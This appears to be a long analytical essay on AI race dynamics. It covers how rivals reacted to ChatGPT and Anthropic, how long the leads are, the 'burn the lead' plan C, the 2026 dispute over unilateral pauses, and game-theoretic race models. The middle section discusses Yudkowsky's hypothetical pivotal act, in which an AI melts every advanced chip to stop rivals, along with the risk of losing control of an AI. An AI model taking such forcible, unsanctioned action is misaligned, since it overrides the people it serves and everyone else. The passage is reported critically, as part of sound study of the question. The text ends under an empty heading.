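OpenAI began raising the cost of AI research before it had produced anything. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to offer everyone in the group much more money to leave. The next day, OpenAI gave each member of the founding team an extra $100,000. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

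The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a much larger effect. That December, Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to it. Google reassigned teams from several departments, including Trust and Safety, to help develop and release AI products before a conference expected in May. Microsoft had invested billions in OpenAI and planned to put OpenAI's technology into the Bing search engine, and Prakash (2023) wrote in Fortune that Google was forced to "rush to market" with its own chatbot. After the first public demonstration went badly, a Google employee called the launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy" (Fortune, 2023). Pichai disagreed, saying that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

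OpenAI reacted similarly when Google caught up. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", the term Google had used three years earlier, and told staff that a new reasoning model would come out the following week, according to Fortune (2025).

By 2026 other companies were trying to catch up with Anthropic. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* (2026) describes how OpenAI decided that March to concentrate on coding and business customers as Anthropic gained ground. Quartz reported that OpenAI's executives called Anthropic's rise a "wake-up call". In April, after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to work faster, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒曝谷歌AI重组内幕* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation. The Reuters report itself, Cai's *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to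 its big AI reshuffle* (2026), says that Brin urged key staff to commit fully to Gemini, Google's main model. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) adds that he also directed resources towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. Many people who worry about AI consider this the most dangerous line of research, and Amodei himself wants the law to limit its speed.

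These reports are good evidence that a new competitor makes others try to go faster, but they provide much less evidence of how much faster anyone went. Some of the reaction moved effort from one kind of AI work to another, as when OpenAI dropped what it called "side quests". Companies also can't get more computing power by urging staff to work faster. Google's next flagship model was two months late in August 2026 despite Brin's efforts, and 财联社 blamed a shortage of computing power and disagreements among the project's leaders.

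In October 2025, Pichai said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "a few months down the line", NDTV reported. He explained that the product still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google. As chief executive of the company that came second, he has an obvious reason to say it was close behind. His estimate also covers only the launch of a product, not how soon Google would have built such a system if OpenAI had never existed, or how much of the later investment would have come without ChatGPT's success.

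Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude gives another rough figure. Anthropic trained the model about half a year before ChatGPT appeared, so withholding it may have postponed the rush by that long, if releasing Claude would have started it. The delay ended when OpenAI, which had also set out to be the careful alternative, released ChatGPT.

The estimates for larger changes are more speculative. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Yudkowsky's view that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world "a year(?) later" (his question mark). He also expected five other organisations to be capable of it within two years of the leader. In an online argument about Anthropic, a commenter guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped, the delay would be five to ten years, because the other companies mostly follow them.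 None of these figures comes from a calculation. If they are right, withholding one product would cause a delay of a few months, and stopping several leading laboratories would cause a delay of one to ten years.

### Grace's case for considering a slowdown

Grace quoted Yudkowsky's estimates because she doubted them. She complained that people who feared extinction from AI had dismissed slowing it down with almost no thought. She said they were willing to try building a perfectly good superintelligence that would prevent all others, but called it delusional to try to persuade enough people not to build a dangerous one. She also suspected them of treating any temporary delay as worthless, though she acknowledged that this might be unfair. Altman's 2015 email fits her description.

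She thinks even a couple of years' delay could be valuable. Safety research would continue, governments and public opinion might change, and each year gives the world eight billion more person-years to find a solution. AI could also be slowed without a world government or sabotage. Researchers can decline to work on dangerous systems, investors can fund other kinds of AI, laboratories can agree on when to stop, and governments can restrict the sale of chips.

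Grace's evidence against inevitability is a list of valuable technologies that people have held back for reasons of safety or ethics:

- The American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- Biologists organised a moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and then adopted guidelines that prohibited some of them.
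- Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic alteration of babies, even without an explicit agreement. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became children.

Some useful technologies go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to make a drug from it until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

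The list shows that technologies someone could profit from often don't get built soon, but it doesn't prove that anyone can hold back AI. AI already earns a great deal of money, whereas nobody expected cloning to make its inventor rich within months or to give one country power over all the others, and many people found cloning repugnant. Most of the restraint in these cases also came from regulators or a whole profession, so the list is better evidence that a common rule can work than that one company can delay a technology by giving it up.

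Grace also questioned whether AI is an arms race at all, using a simple game between two players. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, which costs each player ten. One player's average results are then:

| | The other builds | The other does not build |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
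| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each player does best by copying what the other does. Two players who each expect the other to build end up with −6 each, while two who expect restraint lose nothing. In this game, the belief that someone will build it anyway leads both players to build. The result depends on the chance of destruction. With Grace's invented payoffs, building is never better if that chance is above 90% and always better if it is below 45%, so someone who thinks it is 10% would still race.

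Grace's essay answers several earlier objections. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expected attempts at regulation to fail because people like new technology and the jobs it creates. He also expected such attempts to turn AI researchers against people who worry about safety. Grace replied that many of the researchers are worried too. The median respondent in surveys of the field gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of destroying humanity, so asking for caution could be a way of cooperating with researchers. The writer Scott Alexander had raised the possibility that criticism would discourage the most careful companies first and leave the field to the reckless. This objection is much stronger against a campaign that relies on conscience, which affects the careful most, than against a law that binds every company in its jurisdiction, although rivals in other countries may be outside it.

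Other critics thought that slowing down now would create an overhang or use up delay that might do more good later, when researchers have more advanced systems to study. Grace found these arguments plausible but knew of no analysis that settled them. She tentatively thought that slowing AI was right, but she mainly wanted people to examine the question before rejecting it.

Amodei's position in 2026 lies between hers and Altman's in 2015. He still considers a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, but he also says developers need to slow down enough to get through the present period safely, and he proposes legislation to control the pace of frontier AI development. On that view, AI will still come, but when it arrives depends partly on what companies and governments decide.

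## What a lead can be used for

The first developer to build dangerous AI has a period in which nobody else has such a system. Being first doesn't make anyone safer by itself, so the preemption argument depends on what the developer does in that period. It could use the AI to stop everyone else from building their own, or it could halt development for as long as the lead lasts and work on alignment. A developer could also give up part of its lead early and in public, hoping that others will slow down too.

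### Stopping everyone else

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the most extreme kind of lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. The preemption argument requires only a somewhat weaker decisive advantage, which is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to prevent all rivals from catching up.

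Whether a lead of a few months is decisive depends on how fast AI is improving. Bostrom reasoned that if AI went from human ability to far beyond it in a few days, the front-runner would probably finish before anyone else had started. If the same change took decades, the followers would have time to copy the leader or buy what they needed. If capability doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as the follower. A three-month lead therefore makes the leader 19% more capable if doubling takes a year, eight times as capable if it takes a month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it takes a week. Capability has no natural unit, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why people who expect recursive self-improvement to speed up AI progress care so much about leads that would matter little in another industry.

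A "pivotal act" is Yudkowsky's term for using such an advantage to remove the danger permanently. His usual example, repeated in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt every advanced AI chip in the world. He said he would not actually do this and offered it only to show how powerful the AI would have to be. He argued that an AI strong enough to stop every other developer is also strong enough to be very dangerous to its owner. He concluded that there is no "weak" pivotal act, meaning one that an AI could carry out while still being weak enough to be safe without much alignment work. If he is right, a developer must solve much of the alignment problem before it can use its advantage, and until then the only effect of being ahead is that it could lose control of its AI before others do.

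The economist Robin Hanson doubted that anyone would get such an advantage. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that economic growth comes from many small innovations spread across firms and countries. To get far ahead, one project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, while the others traded with one another, copied one another and hired one another's staff. Firms with a big invention usually sell it, and their competitors learn from what they sell. Yudkowsky answered that when an AI rewrote its own code, the gains would stay with that AI, because each improvement would help it find the next.

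AI development so far looks more like what Hanson expected. Several companies have stayed within months of one another, learning from each other's products and hiring each other's staff. But Yudkowsky was predicting what happens once AI can do most of the research, and a close race before then is weak evidence about how close it will be afterwards.

The plan also causes problems long before anyone carries it out. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on cooperation between AI developers, described them in a 2022 essay on the intention to perform pivotal acts. A company that intends to shut down everyone else's AI by force gives its rivals and every government a good reason to fear it. They may build faster, steal its work or step in before it is ready. The company's own employees also have to wonder who will give the order and whether that person can be trusted with it. Critch thought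 the world might still reach a safe outcome, but he preferred that it do so through many institutions acting openly, with AI developers supplying evidence and tools.

His objection assumes that outsiders find out about the plan and take it seriously. Both seem likely for a company that recruits thousands of people and publishes essays about superintelligence. In the test given earlier, fear of a pivotal act raises *dr*, the risk that the careful actor's speed adds to a rival's AI, years before there is any benefit to offset it. Governments that feel threatened could also turn to sabotage, which is a matter of national policy. If Hanson and Critch are both right, slower progress in AI makes a decisive advantage less likely and gives rivals longer to react to a developer seeking one.

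### Spending the lead on safety

A more modest plan is to get ahead, stop at the strongest system one can still control, use the time for alignment research, and continue before anybody catches up. Scott Alexander describes a version of this, which he calls "plan C", in *Against SURA* (2026). The leading companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause together for as long as they are jointly ahead of the first company that doesn't. They "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned, just before the others would have released theirs.

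They wait until late in the race because they want the best possible AI research assistants. With an AI close to superintelligence, they might get far more alignment work done in a month than the same people could today, and what they learn would apply directly to the system they are about to build. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, says it has many subtle points to get right, and prefers a global pause. He defends plan C as the best he can think of if nobody manages to arrange one.

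To carry this out, a developer needs three abilities, which Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a personal essay by an Anthropic employee. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be, and capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Plan C needs all three in a particular order. The developer first has to recognise the danger point, because good alignment researchers can't help a company that passes it without noticing. It then has to stop there and get enough research done before it has to start again.

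The time available for that research is shorter than the lead itself. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, but a rival does not have to repeat all the leader's work. It can train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, hire people who know how the leader did it, or simply avoid the methods that failed. The leader also needs time to find out that it should stop. Testing a new model takes weeks, and the results may be unclear. With *L* for the lead, *k* for the fraction of it that rivals save by copying, and *n* for the time needed to notice, the usable time is

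*U* = *L*(1 − *k*) − *n*

If the leader is 26 weeks ahead, rivals save a third of that time, and noticing takes four weeks, the leader has about 13 weeks left for alignment research, half the original lead. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem extreme. Under the same assumptions, a six-week lead leaves no time for alignment research.

The developer could keep training while it runs its tests to preserve its lead, but this would take it further past the point where it should have stopped. It could also limit copying by keeping its best model private, since nobody can train on the answers of a model they cannot use. But it would then give up the income from that model while its competitors kept selling theirs. If a rival steals the weights, *k* becomes 1 and there is no usable time, however long the lead was.

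The formula also leaves out a safety margin at the end. If the leader resumes only when its rivals have caught up, they may finish first, so it has to resume earlier. It won't know exactly how close they are, because companies keep their strongest models secret for months, and if it overestimates them, it will cut its research short unnecessarily.

### How long current leads are

Leads among American companies are short. As noted earlier, Amodei estimated that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He runs one of them, Anthropic, and argues both that it should slow down and that China must not win, so he has reasons to overstate or understate the leads.

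Slightly earlier independent measurements are similar. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In late 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run or modify them, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. Both estimates compare released models on benchmarks. They exclude models a company has built but not released, so its real lead could be longer. They may also overstate the abilities of followers who train their models to do well on those tests.

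The leader has also changed. When Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, he was worried about Google. A few months later, his executives were worried about Anthropic. A company that plans to use its lead two years from now cannot count on still having it, and a company that is a fast follower today may be the one that has to decide when to stop.

The lowest estimate of Anthropic's lead, less than a month, comes from *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long LessWrong post by a pseudonymous critic of the company. The post describes what the critic takes to be Anthropic's "revealed strategy", meaning the strategy implied by its actions. On this account, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then use its lead for alignment research, finish the process of AI improving AI, and "gamble on a pivotal act" to stop everyone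 else. The estimate is a forecast of the lead Anthropic will have when it stops racing, whereas Amodei's estimate of a few months describes the gap today. Both could be right if the gap between companies narrows or if copying removes most of it.

How much time plan C would provide therefore depends heavily on who takes part. If one company pauses alone, its lead is the distance to the next American company. If all the leading American companies pause together, they can use the whole distance to China. Keeping the assumptions that rivals save a third of the lead and that noticing takes four weeks, the results are:

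| Lead over the nearest developer still racing | An example | Usable time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | One company alone, slightly above CA23's estimate | None |
| 2 months | Alexander's example of two companies pausing together | 2 weeks |
| 6 months | All American companies, at the low end of Amodei's range for China | 13 weeks |
| 12 months | All American companies, at the high end of that range | 31 weeks |

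An agreement among the careful companies would give them much more usable time than a faster pace by any one of them. Anthropic would gain two weeks of usable time if it worked furiously and doubled a one-month lead, but at least three months if it persuaded every American competitor to stop with it. Racing harder may also make that agreement less likely, because companies that have spent years trying to beat one another would have to trust one another just when they had the most to gain by breaking the agreement.

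Even the longest of these periods is shorter than some people think alignment needs. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not believe that developers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even allowing for the companies' plans to speed up the research with AI. If the work took two years, the lead would have to be a little over three years on the assumptions used here. If AI assistants could cut the work to three months, an American agreement might just be enough. Plan C can succeed only if extra time makes AI safer within weeks or months.

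A lead also lets a company take smaller precautions. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies can reduce the risk by monitoring their models more closely during training and by delaying whenever something looks dangerous. Both cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead of the trailing companies and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, he expects the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would then take more risks. Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, so a pause today would use up the lead before anyone needed it. Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs, sponsored his post, and he says the sponsorship did not influence his views.

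A lead has to accomplish less in his argument than in plan C. A company that is two months ahead can spend two weeks on extra tests and still be ahead. But repeating the tests for every new model would use up the lead, unless the company regained the time in between by going faster.

Anthropic has begun to use a little of its lead to slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the company's promise that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposals to slowing down to 50. After reading the promise, he wrote that he should have said 85. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive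 self-improvement from the dangerous stage, an assumption he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total twelve weeks. Lifland is less scornful, calling the waiting period "non-negligible" and useful as practice, although his group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, with other research continuing, pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days.

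The practice a company gets from stopping may matter more than the delay. Plan C asks a company to stop for the first time when the commercial and military value of continuing is greatest. A company that has already stopped several times will at least know which teams it must redirect, what the delay costs, and whether its managers try to get around the rule.

### Pausing to set an example

A developer that pauses early gets less alignment work done per week than it would by pausing on the brink of superintelligence, but it hopes that competitors, governments and the public will treat the pause as evidence of danger and act on it. In autumn 2026, a dispute broke out over whether companies should pause early regardless of what their rivals did.

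Alexander began it on 31 October with *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that this is the only ethical course, held with no plan for what happens if the race continues. He says its supporters think a company worried about alignment must stop even if it expects the others to continue. They also think employees who share the worry should resign, even if they work on alignment or think their employer is better than its competitors, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries, such as China, to carry on.

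Alexander explains how this view became popular partly through changing hopes for a global pause, which he calls plan A. Until about 2023, people in AI safety mostly thought a global pause very unlikely and prepared for plan C. After ChatGPT drew the general public's attention to AI, they became more hopeful and put more work into a pause. Alexander thinks they were right to do so but have now gone too far. Newcomers either have never heard that anyone took plan C seriously or suspect that it is a plot to speed up AI, and older members treat it as refuted long ago.

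He argues that a global pause gives the best chance of survival but probably will not happen. So in a good share of the futures where humanity survives, the race continued and careful companies handled the end of it well. They can do that only if they are ahead, are willing to use up their lead, and employ good alignment researchers. A company that stops on its own gives up its lead, and resignations deprive it of good alignment researchers.

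Some invented numbers show how the premises work together. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, after which humanity has a 90% chance of survival, and that without a pause, plan C gives a 50% chance. The overall chance of survival is 58%, with 40 of those percentage points coming from plan C. If a campaign for unilateral stopping raises the chance of a global pause to 22% but lowers survival under plan C to 40%, the overall chance falls to 51%. Now suppose instead that plan C gives only a 5% chance of survival, and the campaign lowers it to 4%. The overall chance then rises from 22% to about 23%, so someone who thinks alignment is hopeless under racing conditions can consistently support the campaign.

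Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied two days later in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes come from plan C. He accepts this, given how uncertain everyone is, while respecting people who think alignment under plan C is almost certain to fail. But he disputes Alexander's conclusion because he thinks most of the actions in question help both plans, though not equally. If every careful person stopped at once, plan C would suffer, but one more resignation or call to stop might easily help it. He expects reasonable forms of the campaign to do more good than harm even if the race continues, although he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear.

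The same resignation can both help and hinder safety. A researcher who leaves a laboratory and explains why may alarm legislators, make colleagues more cautious and strengthen the people inside who want to stop at the danger point. But the laboratory also loses a researcher it would need once it had stopped. Which effect is larger depends on who resigns. A well-known engineer who makes models more capable can tell the public a good deal, and leaving doesn't weaken the alignment team. An unknown alignment researcher may get no attention and be hard to replace. Alexander's description of SURA makes no exception for alignment staff, so it includes the case where his objection is strongest.

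Mowshowitz starts from the rule that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He says he isn't a deontologist, meaning someone who thinks certain acts are wrong whatever their results, but that building such a thing seems to him wrong in roughly that way. Because this objection doesn't rest on effects, no measurement of leads or public opinion could refute it. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company that continues, and a company with less than a month of lead to use would find it hard to meet that burden.

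### Conditional pauses

Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked the weakest form of the idea. Irving defends limited or conditional pauses. A frontier company would announce that it had stopped its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research, and would move the affected staff to alignment and products. If its competitors did not follow, it would resume. Irving says that Alexander concedes, deep in his post, that the version he attacks is not the best one.

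The difference matters because it limits what the company can lose. Let *p* be the chance that others follow, *B* the reduction in risk if they do, and *C* the increase in risk if they do not and the company has lost ground. Pausing lowers the risk on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose a general pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. If one company stopped permanently and no one followed, leaving the field to careless rivals, the risk might rise by five points. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if the chance that others followed were above 33%. If the company stopped for only six weeks and no one followed, the risk might rise by half a point, and a 5% chance would be enough. The example shows that a good argument against stopping permanently can be a poor one against stopping for six weeks, though the numbers are invented and prove nothing about the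 real chance.

The pause has some benefits even if nobody follows. The company's researchers have spent those weeks on alignment, although with weaker models than they would have had just before superintelligence, and its product staff have helped it earn money. Plan C saves the lead for the end, while Irving's plan uses some of it earlier to find out whether the race can be stopped. That is most useful to know while there is still time to act on it.

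Irving thinks a conditional promise, in which each company agrees to pause if the others do, may not be easier to get than an ordinary pause. A company gives up nothing under such a promise until everyone pauses, but it has to use ambiguous evidence and some game theory to decide whether its competitors have really paused and what they will do next. Companies tend not to act on such evidence. An ordinary pause needs only a decision by the company's own managers. They can define it in terms of existing teams and projects, which disrupts the work less than a definition negotiated with the whole industry, and then work with other companies and governments on a stricter definition that everybody can use.

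His own plan requires some of the same judgement later. The company must still decide whether competitors have followed closely enough, and whether to resume if one has stopped training runs but continued smaller experiments. If it resumes too readily, nobody will take its next pause seriously, but if it waits too long, it runs into the problem Alexander warned about. A fixed end date would remove much of the difficulty, though competitors would then know exactly how long they had to wait.

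There is very little evidence on whether competitors would follow. Anthropic's six-week delay is the nearest case, and OpenAI reported a similar step on the same day. This shows that two rivals can slow something down at once, but not that one moved because of the other, since a company can hardly decide on, prepare and announce such a step within hours. Both companies also continued their other research. Irving's case would be much stronger if Google or a Chinese company had delayed a model in the following weeks and given Anthropic's decision as the reason.

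### Plan C and nationalism

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a different objection to plan C. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026), he compares Alexander's post with a message from an American technology entrepreneur that he considers openly domineering and nationalist. The two sound nothing alike, and he credits Alexander with trying hard to do right in bad circumstances, but he thinks they recommend "basically the exact same thing". In his view, both argue that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good side, and that we should therefore build it faster to have time for the necessary good deeds before the bad side catches up.

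Buterin appeals to a principle he learned partly from Alexander's essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander had praised logical debate because, unlike violence, it works better for people who are right. Buterin argues that racing, like violence, works equally well for anyone. A Chinese laboratory that sincerely distrusts American companies can make the same argument for speed, and if everyone who feels sure of being the good side acts on it, the race gets faster and nobody is safer. He thinks it may be normal for both sides in a conflict to have good reasons. He claims only medium confidence in all this.

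The objection assumes that outsiders should judge a plan by the conduct it requires, and that people on either side can be careless or sincere. Looking at the leads couldn't settle the second premise. But whether the conduct really is the same could matter a great deal, and that is partly a question of fact. A nationalist who gets ahead carries on, while a company following plan C stops at the danger point. Until then they behave alike, so Buterin's description is accurate for the present, and rivals, who have to respond to what they can see now, have no reason to respond differently to the two.

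Alexander's plan also allows more options than Buterin's summary suggests. It works best when careful companies are far ahead, but their lead can grow either because they speed up or because others are held back. Export controls on chips and better protection against theft would lengthen the lead without speeding up progress at the frontier. These measures would still look hostile to a laboratory in China, which is a large part of Buterin's objection.

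In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Ben Pace, who helps to run LessWrong, quotes part of Alexander's answer. According to Pace, Alexander repeated that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He accepted that those companies might fail to arrange one. Pace finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful. He writes that defending it against so many critics shows bravery if Alexander is right, and foolishness and poor judgment if not.

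Alexander's concession matters because the plan loses its purpose if the companies fail to pause. If careful companies race ahead and then cannot agree to stop, they will have done everything the nationalist recommends, although with better researchers. To prevent this, a company could publish in advance which test results would make it stop, the minimum length of the pause, and who outside the company would check. Its competitors could then distinguish plan C from an ordinary race before the danger point, and its employees would know what they were staying for. The commitment would help only to the extent that the company was ready to keep it under pressure.

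Even CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, gives several reasons for it. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and few other people have laid out a complete plan. If the risk of misalignment were negligible, the strategy might be the best available. Commercial success gives a company influence over policy, and Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 also considers Anthropic's models better behaved than OpenAI's in everyday ways. These points count against SURA as Alexander defines it, because a company that stopped for good would lose much of its commercial success and probably some of its influence. A six-week pause would barely affect either.

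Another reason CA23 gives is that present-day humans are not very moral, so Anthropic might plausibly want to gather power itself instead of leaving decisions to everyone else. But Anthropic's staff are present-day humans too, which shows how much the strategy depends on trusting the people who carry it out. Buterin's Chinese laboratory could make the same argument about Anthropic.

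## What models of racing say about risk

How much of its lead a developer can use for safety depends on how its rivals respond. Economists and game theorists study this with models in which each developer picks the speed and caution that suit it best, given what it expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later papers on AI races often cite. Its main result for two teams takes a few lines of algebra to derive.

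### Two teams and a gap

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values the other team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At an enmity of 0, a team values the other's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

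Now let both teams know that the leader is ahead in capability by a gap of Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. To win instead, the follower has to set its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and its average payoff is then about *s* − Δ. It is indifferent when

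*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*)

Subtracting *s* from both sides leaves *se* = Δ, so the winner's safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*

or 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. Any more safety than that would tempt the follower to overtake.

| Gap | Enmity | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

Both sides of the dispute over speed can use this formula to support their case. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader that extends its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. But a careful actor that starts 0.2 behind raises the risk as it catches up, and when it draws level, the winner takes no precautions. If it then pulls 0.2 ahead, the risk returns to 60%, the same as when the other team led. OpenAI and Anthropic both entered the field behind an established leader, so under this model their first years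 of catching up increased the risk.

Enmity (*e*) matters as much as the gap. A company that doubles its lead gains nothing if it also convinces its rival that losing would be twice as bad. People who argue for preemption normally warn that the other side's victory would be a catastrophe, and when the other side believes the same about theirs, these warnings raise *e*.

Armstrong and his co-authors also varied what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2. With that range, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice as much as a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

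| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk rises when teams know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. The exception is a race in which capability counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with more teams, the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take more risks.

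### A race for a commercial prize

Each team in that model makes one choice and then waits for the result. Gan instead models the race over time, during the takeoff, the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Each gives 5% to safety and chooses a fixed share for capability research. Computing power doubles every six months whatever they choose.

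The monthly danger combines state risk from having capable models with transition risk from making them more capable. Safety research reduces both. A year of it cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two thirds, so delay can be worthwhile. A catastrophe at any one of the three laboratories destroys what all of them own.

Finishing early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. To see how this drives the race, Gan works out how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates. With *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize share *π* and a number *κ* for how much a head start helps,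 the hurdle is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3% a month

If one rule delayed all three laboratories equally, nobody's odds of winning would change, so the hurdle would be only the discount rate, 0.25%. Racing laboratories therefore reject many months of delay that they would all accept if the others delayed too.

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
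|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, if speed did not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, which gets less than a thousandth of all computing power. The takeoff finishes only because total computing power keeps growing.

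If only one laboratory adopts the rule's share, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the rule achieves when it binds all three laboratories. Most of it comes from the laboratory's own restraint, since the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the rivals had not reacted. The 18-point reduction is a large benefit to the world, but the laboratory finishes about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to roughly 1%. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were smaller compared with what the laboratories own anyway, a modest slowdown by one of them would make the others speed up.

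The numbers in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose 50%. The model adds the comparison with the other rows, which changes with the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest for the prize also matters less in this milder case, where it accounts for 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which one can remove the causes of the race.

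The calibration fails for some inputs. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, 50% is not the laboratories' best choice at any strength of contest. At the original strength, they choose the maximum of 95%. The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because the laboratories would then exceed 50% even without a prize to win. The median AI researcher's estimate is lower, between 5% and 10%, though Gan argues that the model needs a higher figure because it assumes a fast takeoff. If safety research is only half as productive as he assumes, he finds no stable outcome in his tests in which the three laboratories behave alike.

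Gan also tested remedies that do not limit speed. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk under racing from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by racing harder. With the same safety spending, a common rule that slowed every laboratory would cut the risk to 4%. He expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, to leave the pace unchanged, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up. Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the laboratories as much as the rule does, since none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. Real open-source releases are late and incomplete, and they also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits.

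### When rivals can watch and respond

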